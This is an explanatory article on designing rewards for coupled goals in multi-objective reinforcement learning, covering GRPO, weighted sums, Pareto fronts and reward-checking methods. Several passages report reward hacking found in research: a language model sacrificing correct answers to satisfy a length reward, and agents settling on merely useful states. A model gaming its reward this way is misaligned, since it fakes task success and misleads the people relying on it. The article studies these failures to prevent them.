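# Designing Rewards for Coupled Goals in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning

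## Reinforcement learning with more than one objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program (the agent) acts, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in future. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent has several objectives, each with its own reward. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operator wants plenty of electricity, enough water for irrigation and little risk of flooding. Similarly, developers of language models often train a model with one reward for correct answers and others for format, length or style.

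Objectives can compete, so that more of one means less of another. Goals are coupled when meeting one is worth more if the agent also meets the others. For example, a short answer to a mathematics question is valuable if it is right but nearly worthless if it is wrong. In such cases the designer wants joint success, meaning that the agent meets all the goals in the same attempt, but it is easy to write rewards that don't lead to it.

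### How an agent learns from one reward

At each moment, a robot carrying a parcel across town in the rain is in some state, which includes its position, the weather and how wet the parcel is. The robot takes an action, such as turning left or stopping under an awning, and the environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. An episode is one complete attempt, from the depot to wherever the trip ends. The standard theory assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant. If it doesn't record whether the parcel has already been soaked, a policy based only on the state can't take the soaking into account.

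The agent's aim is the total reward over the episode, which is called the return. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, which gives the discounted return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end, and it also sets how far ahead the agent looks. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that the horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 100 steps, and a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the horizon is ten steps. Because most tasks involve chance, the optimal policy is defined as the one with the highest average return. The definition uses only the return, so the reward has to include anything the designer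 cares about.

Of the several ways to search for a good policy, the policy gradient matters most here because developers usually use it to train language models with rewards. The policy is a neural network whose adjustable parameters $\theta$ determine the probability of each action. In the simplest version, a 1992 algorithm called REINFORCE, the agent runs its current policy for some episodes and records its actions and rewards. For each action, it then shifts the parameters in the direction that makes that action more probable, by an amount proportional to the return that followed. It repeats the process with the new policy.

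This works, but it is noisy. Suppose one route earns a return of 10 and another earns 12. Both numbers are positive, so both routes become more probable whenever the agent happens to try them, and the accident of which one it tried more often can swamp the small difference between them. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline. With a baseline of 11 the routes score −1 and +1, and the update pushes them in opposite directions. In symbols, the direction of the update is

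$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards and $b(s_t)$ is the baseline. Roy shows that a baseline which depends only on the state leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, so the reduction in noise costs nothing in accuracy. The natural choice is the average return the policy gets from that state. The difference $G_t - b(s_t)$ then estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action did than the average alternative.

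### The advantage in GRPO

For a language model, the prompt plays the part of the state. The usual simplification treats the whole response as a single action, with one reward at the end. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second neural network, typically about as large as the model in training, and this is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without the second network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the group's own average as the baseline. (The letter $G$ now stands for the size of the group and no longer for a return.) The advantage of response $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

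$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The full method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift away from a reference copy.

DeepSeek-AI used groups of sixteen responses to train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If eight of the sixteen are correct, the correct ones each get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.87 and each of the fifteen failures gets about −0.26, so a rare success is reinforced strongly. If all sixteen are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a reward function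 therefore yields almost no update when it gives most of a group the same score, however many of those responses were wrong.

When GRPO adds up several rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can hide how many of them a response earned. For example, two responses might be scored on two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that the advantages are identical in both cases after the division, so earning both rewards gets no more credit than earning one. A variant of GRPO that leaves out the standard deviation separates the two cases, but Liu and colleagues found that it did not improve training overall.

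With policy gradients, the agent learns mostly from what it already does. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model in which the score behind each response's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the advantage. A mediocre response with probability 0.5 and advantage 0.2 grows at a rate of 0.1. An excellent one with probability 0.01 and advantage 0.9 grows at 0.009, about eleven times more slowly. A policy can therefore drift towards a common, passable response even when a much better one is available.

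### From one reward to a reward vector

With several objectives, the environment gives a reward vector with one entry per objective instead of a single number. A policy's value is also a vector, containing the expected return for each objective.

A single reward is enough to rank any two policies or show that they tie, but two rewards may not be. One policy may deliver more parcels while another keeps more of them dry, and their reward vectors alone are not enough to determine which is better unless one policy dominates the other. A policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal policies together form the Pareto front. The front can contain a great many policies, and some may be useless to the person affected by the result.

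To choose among policies, someone has to supply a utility function, which converts a reward vector into a single number that measures how good the result is. The most common kind is a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. There are many other kinds, and coupled goals generally need one of those.

Hayes and colleagues also treat the choice of when to apply the utility function as a basic design decision. If people benefit from the average over many runs, the designer should average the returns first and then apply the utility function. If each run matters by itself, the designer should apply the utility function to each run's returns and then average the results. Their example of the second case is medicine, where a patient lives with the outcome of one course of treatment and does not benefit from a good average across other patients. The order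 makes no difference with a weighted sum, but it can change which policy is best when the goals are coupled.

### The parcel example

Suppose the robot can choose among three policies. Under "Wait", it stays in the depot, so the parcel stays dry but never arrives. Under "Open road", it goes directly through the rain, and the parcel nearly always arrives but is usually wet. Under "Covered route", it goes through arcades and underpasses, and the parcel either arrives dry or gets wet and never arrives. One reward is 1 if the parcel arrives, and the other is 1 if the parcel is dry at the end. Neither reward is discounted.

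| Policy | Delivered and dry | Delivered but wet | Dry but not delivered | Neither | Expected (delivered, dry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | (0, 1) |
| Open road | 10% | 85% | 0% | 5% | (0.95, 0.10) |
| Covered route | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% | (0.40, 0.40) |

The owner wants the parcel delivered dry, and a parcel that arrives wet or stays in the depot is no use. The owner's utility is therefore 1 when both goals are met and 0 otherwise. The first column gives its average, which is 0 for Wait, 0.10 for Open road and 0.40 for Covered route. Covered route is best, even though it fails 60% of the time.

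Covered route looks much less impressive in the last column. It is Pareto-optimal among the three, since Wait delivers less and Open road keeps fewer parcels dry, but it leads on neither objective, and no fixed weights give it the highest score. If the robot may also choose at random, Covered route is no longer Pareto-optimal. A robot that tosses a fair coin before each trip to choose between Wait and Open road averages (0.475, 0.55), which is higher than Covered route's (0.40, 0.40) on both objectives, but it delivers a dry parcel only 5% of the time.

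The averages mislead here because they don't show how often both goals are met on the same trip. A policy with the same averages, (0.40, 0.40), could have a joint success rate of zero if it delivered a wet parcel on 40% of trips, kept a dry one in the depot on another 40%, and failed at both on the rest. The order of multiplying and averaging also matters. Multiplying the two rewards within each trip works because the product is 1 only for a dry, delivered parcel. But if the designer multiplies the averages instead, Covered route scores 0.16 and the coin toss about 0.26, so the wrong policy ranks higher.

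### Two failures and their names

Two things commonly go wrong when an agent trains on coupled goals.

In overshadowing, one objective's reward drives learning so strongly that the agent neglects the others. The objective that takes over is usually the easy one. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to find the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, the model wrote a solution of 205 tokens (word fragments) and reached the right answer, 4. After training on the sum of a correctness reward and a reward for staying under a length limit of 200 tokens, it gave the wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens. The model had settled on being short, even though a short correct answer would have earned both rewards.

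The other failure comes from the partial-goal payoff, the reward an agent earns for meeting only some of the coupled goals. Open road earns the delivery reward on 95% of its trips, but the parcel is ruined on most of those. If the partial-goal payoff is large enough, partial success becomes the best policy under the reward as written, and better training does not help because a perfect learner would learn the same policy. Overshadowing can happen even when joint success has the highest score, because the agent may never discover this. In practice the two failures often occur together, since an easy objective can overshadow the others only if meeting it alone earns a reward.

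Adding rewards together can work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, was trained on the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. In contrast, *COPO* (2025) describes how a model trained with the same kind of pair quickly learns the format and ignores the quality of its reasoning. The starting model could plausibly explain the difference, since a model that already gets some answers right can learn from those successes, but these two papers alone cannot establish that.

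"Overshadowing" and "partial-goal payoff" are descriptive labels, and searching for them will turn up little. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use three terms for overshadowing or parts of it. "Reward-profile collapse" is the loss of information when a fixed sum combines several rewards into one number, "shortcut lock-in" is the stage at which the easy rewards become dominant, and "aggregation-induced reward hacking" is the result, in which accuracy falls while the total reward rises. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) uses "gradient domination" for easy objectives suppressing the learning signal for harder ones. *COPO* attributes the problem to "advantage degeneration", in which the responses in a group come to earn the same reward and their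 advantages shrink toward zero. Liu and colleagues use "reward collapse" for the narrower problem of different reward combinations ending up with the same advantage.

The partial-goal payoff has fewer names. Shang and colleagues discuss rewarding "partially correct outputs" and the attraction of "mediocre" ones. Li and colleagues write of rules that reward "single-channel success", where a channel is one of the separate rewards. Li and colleagues also use the term "multi-reward hacking", which overlaps with both the partial-goal payoff and overshadowing. They define it as a property of the combined reward, whose best policy is worse by the true standard than some alternative. This is close to the partial-goal payoff, but the training runs they report under that name look like overshadowing, because correctness collapses as the easier reward climbs.

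## Writing a separate reward for each objective

Best practices for writing rewards don't exist yet, according to the computer scientist Brad Knox, who sketches some in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. In a workable procedure along those lines, the designer lists the outcomes that matter, ranks them as the person who wants the task done would, writes one measure for each objective, puts the measures on a common range, and checks that the resulting numbers reproduce the ranking.

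### Listing and ranking the outcomes

A first list of objectives usually mixes things people want with ways of getting them. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest asking why each item matters, and asking again until the answers are basic enough. Someone who wants a car to avoid traffic and roadworks really wants a short trip, and someone who wants it to avoid tolls wants a cheap one. In the parcel example, "delivered" and "dry" would stay on the list, but "stay under the arcades" would drop off because its only purpose is to keep the parcel dry.

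The parcel's owner ranks a dry delivery first and the other three outcomes tied for last. Some gambles are worth ranking too, such as a 40% chance of a dry delivery against a guaranteed wet one, because most policies are gambles over outcomes.

### One measure per objective

Each measure should record how far the agent achieved the objective, not whether it behaved in a way that usually leads there. Knox gives the example of an agent that has to reach a goal square on a grid as quickly as possible. With a reward of −1 per step, the return is minus the number of steps taken, so the agent maximises it by arriving as soon as possible. A reward of +1 for each step towards the goal fails because the agent can collect more by stepping away and back forever than by reaching the goal.

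*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can be disastrous. Its example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. From there it can move to a stepping stone, which gives a reward of -1 per step, and then to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and leaving the ordinary state takes about 100 steps. An agent that keeps heading for the goal gets a total reward of 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

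Now suppose the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of +1 instead of −1, because it is on the way to the goal. Heading for the goal earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, but standing on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. The best policy under the new reward is therefore to stand there forever. Under the true reward, that policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues describe the faulty reward as a mixture, $(1-\beta)r + \beta V$, where $r$ is the true reward, $V$ measures how much a state helps the agent get reward later, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of confusion between the two. They prove that for any fixed $\beta$ above zero, the best policy under the mixture is the worst under the true reward, provided that the goal's reward is large enough and the ordinary state is hard enough to leave.

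The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't return often to the states with high reward but can linger in states that are merely useful. They cite an agent that played *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from human feedback. It had to cross a ladder to get a key, but it stayed at the top.

People's rankings can introduce the same mistake. Someone comparing two half-finished trips may favour the one that looks likely to end well, and the usual method of learning a reward from such comparisons then treats promising positions as rewarding in themselves. Ranking complete trips is therefore safer. If the agent needs guidance along the way, the designer can add a shaping reward, but should keep it separate from the reward that defines the goal.

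*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests further checking whether the list of measures leaves out any outcome or counts one twice. For example, a car with no reward for comfort may brake and accelerate hard, and separate penalties for collisions and repair bills penalize the car twice for the same dent.

### A common range

Raw measures come in different units, so their relative sizes mean little. Suppose the parcel's owner also cares about speed. Trip time in seconds runs into the thousands while dryness is 0 or 1, and adding the two would leave dryness with almost no influence. One fix is to decide on the worst and best plausible values for a whole episode and rescale:

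$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}$$

If the worst trip takes 60 minutes and the best takes 10, a 25-minute trip scores 0.7.

The range should cover the total for the episode, not a single step. If the robot earned 1 for dryness at every step instead of once at the end, it would earn 100 for spending 100 steps in the depot, but only 1 for a delivery. The choice of worst case also implicitly weights the objective. With the range above, saving five minutes is worth 0.1. If the designer had set the worst case at 510 minutes, the same saving would be worth 0.01. A common range therefore makes the measures easier to compare, but it doesn't settle how important each objective is.

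The learning algorithm can also change the relative sizes of the rewards the designer chose. Knox warns about clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards. If a designer sets −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving, but the algorithm limits every reward to between −1 and 1, the penalty for a collision becomes only as large as the reward for arriving. Normalisation during training can change the relative sizes again.

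Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, also use ranges to set the weights. A language model proposes the measures and a likely minimum and maximum for each over an episode. The method then makes up pairs of episodes within those ranges, collects judgements about which episode in each pair is better, and fits weights to the judgements. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, a language model judged the pairs using a realistic written description of one set of objectives. The resulting reward had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. A reward that the language model wrote directly from the same description had a correlation of 0.27. The method usually beat direct prompting, but it did worse on one of the two sets of objectives in a traffic task.

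Money is another possible common unit. Knox and colleagues propose asking what people would pay for each outcome, and cite the US Department of Transportation, which valued reductions in the risk of death at the equivalent of $11.6 million per life in 2020. Rewards in dollars can be added without weights. But if the goals are coupled, the designer would have to price combinations of outcomes, because the parcel's owner would pay for a dry delivery but not for a dry parcel that is never delivered.

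### Checking the numbers against the ranking

The last step is to calculate the return for each outcome on the list and see whether the order matches the ranking. Knox's example is a self-driving car whose return is 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked (idling) and −50 for a crash. Those three are in the right order. The trouble appears with a policy that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on 10%:

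$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$$

Since 4 is more than 0, the reward favours driving, but many people would rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

The reward ranked the three outcomes correctly but set the wrong gaps between them. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when the probability of success $p$ satisfies $10p - 50(1-p) = 0$, which gives $p = 5/6$. Driving therefore has the higher expected reward unless the car crashes on at least one trip in six. For an owner who would accept at most one crash in 1,000 trips, the crash penalty would have to be 9,990.

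Many published rewards fail a simpler check, which is whether a car that stays parked gets a higher return than one that crashes halfway to its destination. Knox and colleagues examined nine reward functions from research on self-driving cars, and seven gave the crash a higher return, though one of the seven was for a racing game. This can happen when the total reward for progress is larger than the penalty for crashing. For example, a car that earns +1 for each of four steps and then −1 for crashing gets a return of 3, while a parked car gets 0. Even the stricter of the two rewards that passed would give driving a higher average return than staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

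If penalties are large, an agent that is still learning to drive may settle on never moving. Knox and colleagues would deal with this by starting from a better policy, or by reducing the penalty at first and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns the check into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Knox's example has four items (success, parked, the gamble and crash), which make six pairs. Only the gamble and parked are in the wrong order, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The score weights every pair equally, so a dangerous reward can still score fairly well.

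In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of candidate rewards for a small simulated task. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. These scores were based on a ranking from the task's true performance measure, so the benefit could be smaller if the ranking came from a person who makes mistakes.

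The parcel example fails the check badly if the designer adds the two rewards. The expected totals are 1.05 for Open road, 1.00 for Wait and 0.80 for Covered route, but the owner prefers Covered route, then Open road, then Wait. The two rankings agree on one pair and disagree on two, so the score is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

### A test for coupling

Each of the parcel rewards measures its own goal perfectly, so the fault must lie in adding them. A simple test shows when adding is wrong. For two goals that the agent either meets or misses, let $U(1,1)$ be the utility of meeting both, $U(1,0)$ the utility of meeting only the first, and so on. The test compares the gain from adding the second goal when the agent has met the first with the gain when it has not:

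$$U(1,1) - U(1,0) \quad \text{against} \quad U(0,1) - U(0,0)$$

If the gains are equal, the goals are additive. If the gain on the left is larger, they are coupled, and if it is smaller, they substitute for each other. Swapping the two goals does not change the result. The table shows the results for the parcel and two other pairs of goals with invented utilities.

| First and second goals | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Gain with the first | Gain without the first | Result |
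|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel; keep it dry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Coupled |
| Deliver the parcel; sweep the depot | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Add |
| Text the recipient; phone the recipient | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Substitutes |

The test needs actual utilities, not just the order of the outcomes. Suppose meeting both goals is worth 1 and meeting neither is worth 0. If meeting either one alone is worth 0.5, the goals' values add. If it is worth 0.1, the goals are coupled, even though the order of the outcomes is the same.

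An owner who can't put numbers on the outcomes can choose between two coin tosses instead. In the first, the robot meets both goals on heads and neither on tails. In the second, it meets only the first goal on heads and only the second on tails. The goals are coupled if the owner prefers the first toss, substitutes if the owner prefers the second, and additive if the owner has no preference. The parcel's owner would take the first toss because it yields a dry delivery half the time and the second never does.

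The robot meets each goal half the time under either toss, so any weighted sum of the two rewards gives both tosses the same score. No choice of weights can therefore express coupling between the goals.

Knox and colleagues describe a similar problem with a single measure. If a taxi's reward is the proportion of the route it completes, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second, because half a trip usually has much less than half the value of a whole one.

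### Trial and error

Many designers write a reward, train an agent with it, and adjust the numbers based on the result. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then studied the consequences in Hungry Thirsty, the simulated task that Muslimani and colleagues later used. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

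Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate (the size of each update), the new rankings barely correlated with the original, at between 0.04 and 0.12. A reward may therefore owe its success to the set-up it was tested in, and a designer who tunes by trial and error can't easily tell whether it does.

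They also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward and a learning algorithm for the task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. More seriously, 53% of all participants submitted rewards whose best policy failed at the task when the food and water were in opposite corners.

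A common cause was that people scored each state by how good it seemed and gave little thought to how the rewards would add up. Booth and colleagues saw this in 83% of participants. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 on most steps. The food is nine steps away. A lucky round trip might include ten steps of eating, nine steps back to the water while hungry and thirsty, and nine steps to the food again while only hungry, and it would average only about 0.13 per step.

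Nearly all of Booth and colleagues' participants (97%) added rewards for intermediate progress, although every available algorithm could learn the task without them. The habit may be widespread. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) found that 10 of 11 participants chose frequent rewards over rare ones in *Lunar Lander*, another simulated task. Booth and colleagues studied only one simple task, so their percentages may not hold for others.

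### Replacing the reward with tests

One response is to have designers write several test functions instead of a single reward, as Yu, Wu and Ke propose in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2026). Each test evaluates a complete episode. Pass-fail tests define success, and the agent aims to pass all of them. Indicative tests return a number, such as average speed, and guide the learning.

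The method repeatedly compares pairs of episodes. The episode that passes more tests wins. If the two are level, they are compared on the individual pass-fail tests, starting with the one that agents have passed least often, and then on the indicative tests, starting with the least developed. Two episodes that pass everything tie. A neural network learns to give the winners higher returns, and a second network spreads each return over the steps of the episode. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains the policy on these per-step rewards. The designer sets a threshold for each test but no weights.

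Yu and colleagues tried this on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of tasks, and it matched or beat the suite's handwritten rewards. In one task a two-legged robot has to run at a speed of 8 with its torso upright and at a height of at least 1.2. The handwritten reward is

$$\frac{3 \times \text{height} + \text{upright}}{4} \times \frac{5 \times \text{speed} + 1}{6}$$

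where each term is a score for that objective. The robot trained on this reward stayed upright but did not keep its torso high enough, even though height has three times the weight of uprightness. The coupling test suggests one reason. Posture and speed are coupled, because speed earns nothing if both posture scores are zero, but height and uprightness simply add. A fast, upright robot with a height score of zero would still earn a quarter of the maximum. The test-driven robot ran equally fast and met both posture requirements.

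However, the test-driven robot's height, speed and posture were less steady, and the method learned more slowly at first because it also had to learn the reward. When Yu and colleagues switched the learning algorithm to PPO, the method fell well short of the handwritten rewards on some tasks.

For the parcel, one test for delivery and one for dryness would together define success exactly as the owner does. But no available policy passes both tests every time, so the choice of policy still depends on the returns that the method learns, and the comparisons fix only the order of those returns. Returns of 2 for passing both tests, 1 for passing one and 0 for passing neither would fit that order. Adding the two rewards gives the same totals, and Open road still beats Covered route under them.

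## Adding the rewards with weights

The usual way to combine several rewards is a weighted sum. With $k$ objectives, the agent's single reward at each step is

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k$$

Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best, so designers usually make the weights add up to 1. Adding rewards with weights is called linear scalarisation, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as by far the most popular method for multi-objective problems. It suits goals whose values add, but when the goals are coupled, it can choose the wrong policy whatever the weights.

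### Why it is the default

A weighted sum leaves an ordinary problem with one reward, which any standard algorithm can work on. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, show why. The weighted sum of the expected returns equals the expected return of the weighted sum:

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i r_{i,t}\right]$$

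The designer can therefore combine the rewards at every step and give the agent one number.

Other utility functions generally lack this property. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which an agent earns the reward vector (0, 3) on one step and (3, 0) on the next. The utility function penalises shortfalls from a target of (3, 3), mainly the largest one. The two rewards add up to (3, 3), so the episode as a whole scores 0, the best possible result. But if the designer scores each step separately and adds the scores, the total is −3.03.

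A non-linear utility can also make the best action depend on past rewards. Suppose the utility is the smaller of two totals, and the agent can choose between a reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). If its totals so far are (3, 3), it should take the first and finish with (7, 7). If they are (5, 0), it should take the second, because (5, 5) has a higher minimum than (9, 4). A policy that depends only on the current state can't do both unless the state includes the totals. With a weighted sum, the past totals don't affect which action is best, so an optimal policy can ignore them.

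The weighted sum is popular in large part because it is convenient. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) similarly argues that the history of rewards in general has more to do with what is easy to compute than with what rewards can express. Replacing the weighted sum can also break the learning algorithm. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that combining the objectives in PPO with a smooth maximum instead of a sum failed because the result was no longer a valid advantage.

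Sometimes a weighted sum is the right choice. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine that produces several minerals. Each objective is the number of kilos of one mineral, and the weights are the market prices. The weighted sum is the total value of the mine's output, and a kilo of one mineral is worth the same however much of the others the mine produces. If prices change daily, the owner can compute in advance a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible set of prices, then choose from it each morning.

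### The parcel example at every weight

Let $w$ be the weight on delivery and $1-w$ the weight on dryness. The expected score of each policy is then:

- Wait: $0 \times w + 1 \times (1-w) = 1-w$
- Open road: $0.95w + 0.10(1-w) = 0.10 + 0.85w$
- Covered route: $0.40w + 0.40(1-w) = 0.40$

| Weight on delivery | Wait | Open road | Covered route | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Wait |
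| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.40 | Open road |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.40 | Open road |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.40 | Open road |

Wait beats Covered route whenever $w$ is below 0.6, and Open road beats Covered route whenever $w$ is above about 0.353. Every possible weight falls in at least one of these ranges, so Covered route never wins.

Covered route falls well short of being selected. Its most favorable weight is about 0.486, where Wait and Open road tie at 0.514. A covered route that delivered a dry parcel on half of its trips, and failed at both goals on the rest, would still lose at every weight. The owner would prefer such a route to the other two policies once its success rate passed 10%, but a weighted sum could select it only above 51.4%.

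The calculation also shows what a designer would see while tuning. As $w$ rises from 0, the best policy is to stay in the depot until $w$ reaches 0.486, and then it is suddenly to drive through the rain. The designer might reasonably conclude that the right weight lies somewhere in between and keep searching for it, but there is nothing to find. (Weights also affect how fast an agent learns each objective. These figures assume a perfect learner.)

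Even when suitable weights exist, they can be hard to find. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley worked on agents that should avoid harmful side effects. In a 2022 Alignment Forum post, they report that on some problems, tuning a single-reward agent until it found a safe policy took much more time and effort than tuning a multi-objective one.

### The convex edge

The problem is easier to see on a graph with the delivery rate on the horizontal axis and the dryness rate on the vertical axis. Wait is at (0, 1), Open road is at (0.95, 0.10), and Covered route is at (0.40, 0.40). Covered route is well below the straight line between the other two, which has a dryness rate of 0.62 at a delivery rate of 0.40.

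For any weights, all the points with the same score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the score means sliding the line up and to the right as far as it can go while still touching an available policy. Whatever the slope, the last policy it touches is Wait, Open road or both. In general, a weighted sum can find only the policies on the outer convex edge of what is achievable, so no weights select a policy inside a dent in the Pareto front. With three or more objectives, a flat surface replaces the line, but the result is the same, as *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains for training language models.

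Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues called this a fundamental limitation in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008) and published three test problems with known Pareto fronts. The mine can have the same problem as the parcel. Roijers and colleagues imagine two sites that each yield a different mineral and a third that yields both, but in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients who want different things, yet it may lie in a dent in the Pareto front, where no mineral prices would give it the highest score.

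*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that if policies may be random, the achievable averages form a convex shape, so weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy. This helps someone who cares only about averages, but not the parcel's owner, because the dent is filled by mixtures of Wait and Open road, and none of them delivers a dry parcel on more than 10% of trips. Once random policies are allowed, Covered route is no longer on the Pareto front, so even a method that found the whole front would discard it.

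The dent is only part of the problem, because averages leave out how often the robot meets both goals on the same trip. No way of combining them can therefore recover the owner's preference. Taking the smaller of the two averages, for example, fails just as multiplying them did. Covered route scores highest of the three original policies under this rule, but a robot that takes Open road on 54% of trips and waits on the rest would score higher, at about 0.514, while delivering a dry parcel on only about 5% of trips.

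### What a single reward can express

A better-designed single reward might do what weights can't. Most formal work on this question concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a particular task is one of them.

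For example, an agent might alternate between two states and choose action 1 or action 2 in each. The designer accepts the two policies that take different actions in the two states and rejects the two that take the same action in both. Together, the accepted policies take each action once in each state, and so do the rejected ones, so the two pairs have the same combined return under any Markov reward. If both accepted policies are optimal, the rejected ones must be optimal too.

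*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that two rewards with pass marks can solve this. One reward gives +1 for action 2 and has a pass mark of 2, and the other gives −1 for action 2 and has a pass mark of −8. Together they require the discounted count of action 2 to be between 2 and 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the acceptable policies have counts of about 4.7 and 5.3, and the unacceptable ones have counts of 0 and 10.

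Miura also proves that a single reward with a pass mark can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies exactly when no mixture of acceptable policies takes the same actions in the same states, equally often, as a mixture of unacceptable ones. With several rewards, each with its own pass mark, the only requirement is that no single unacceptable policy matches a mixture of acceptable ones in this way. For the parcel, pass marks of 0.3 on both averages would accept Covered route and reject Wait and Open road, which no weights can do, but they would also accept the coin toss between Wait and Open road.

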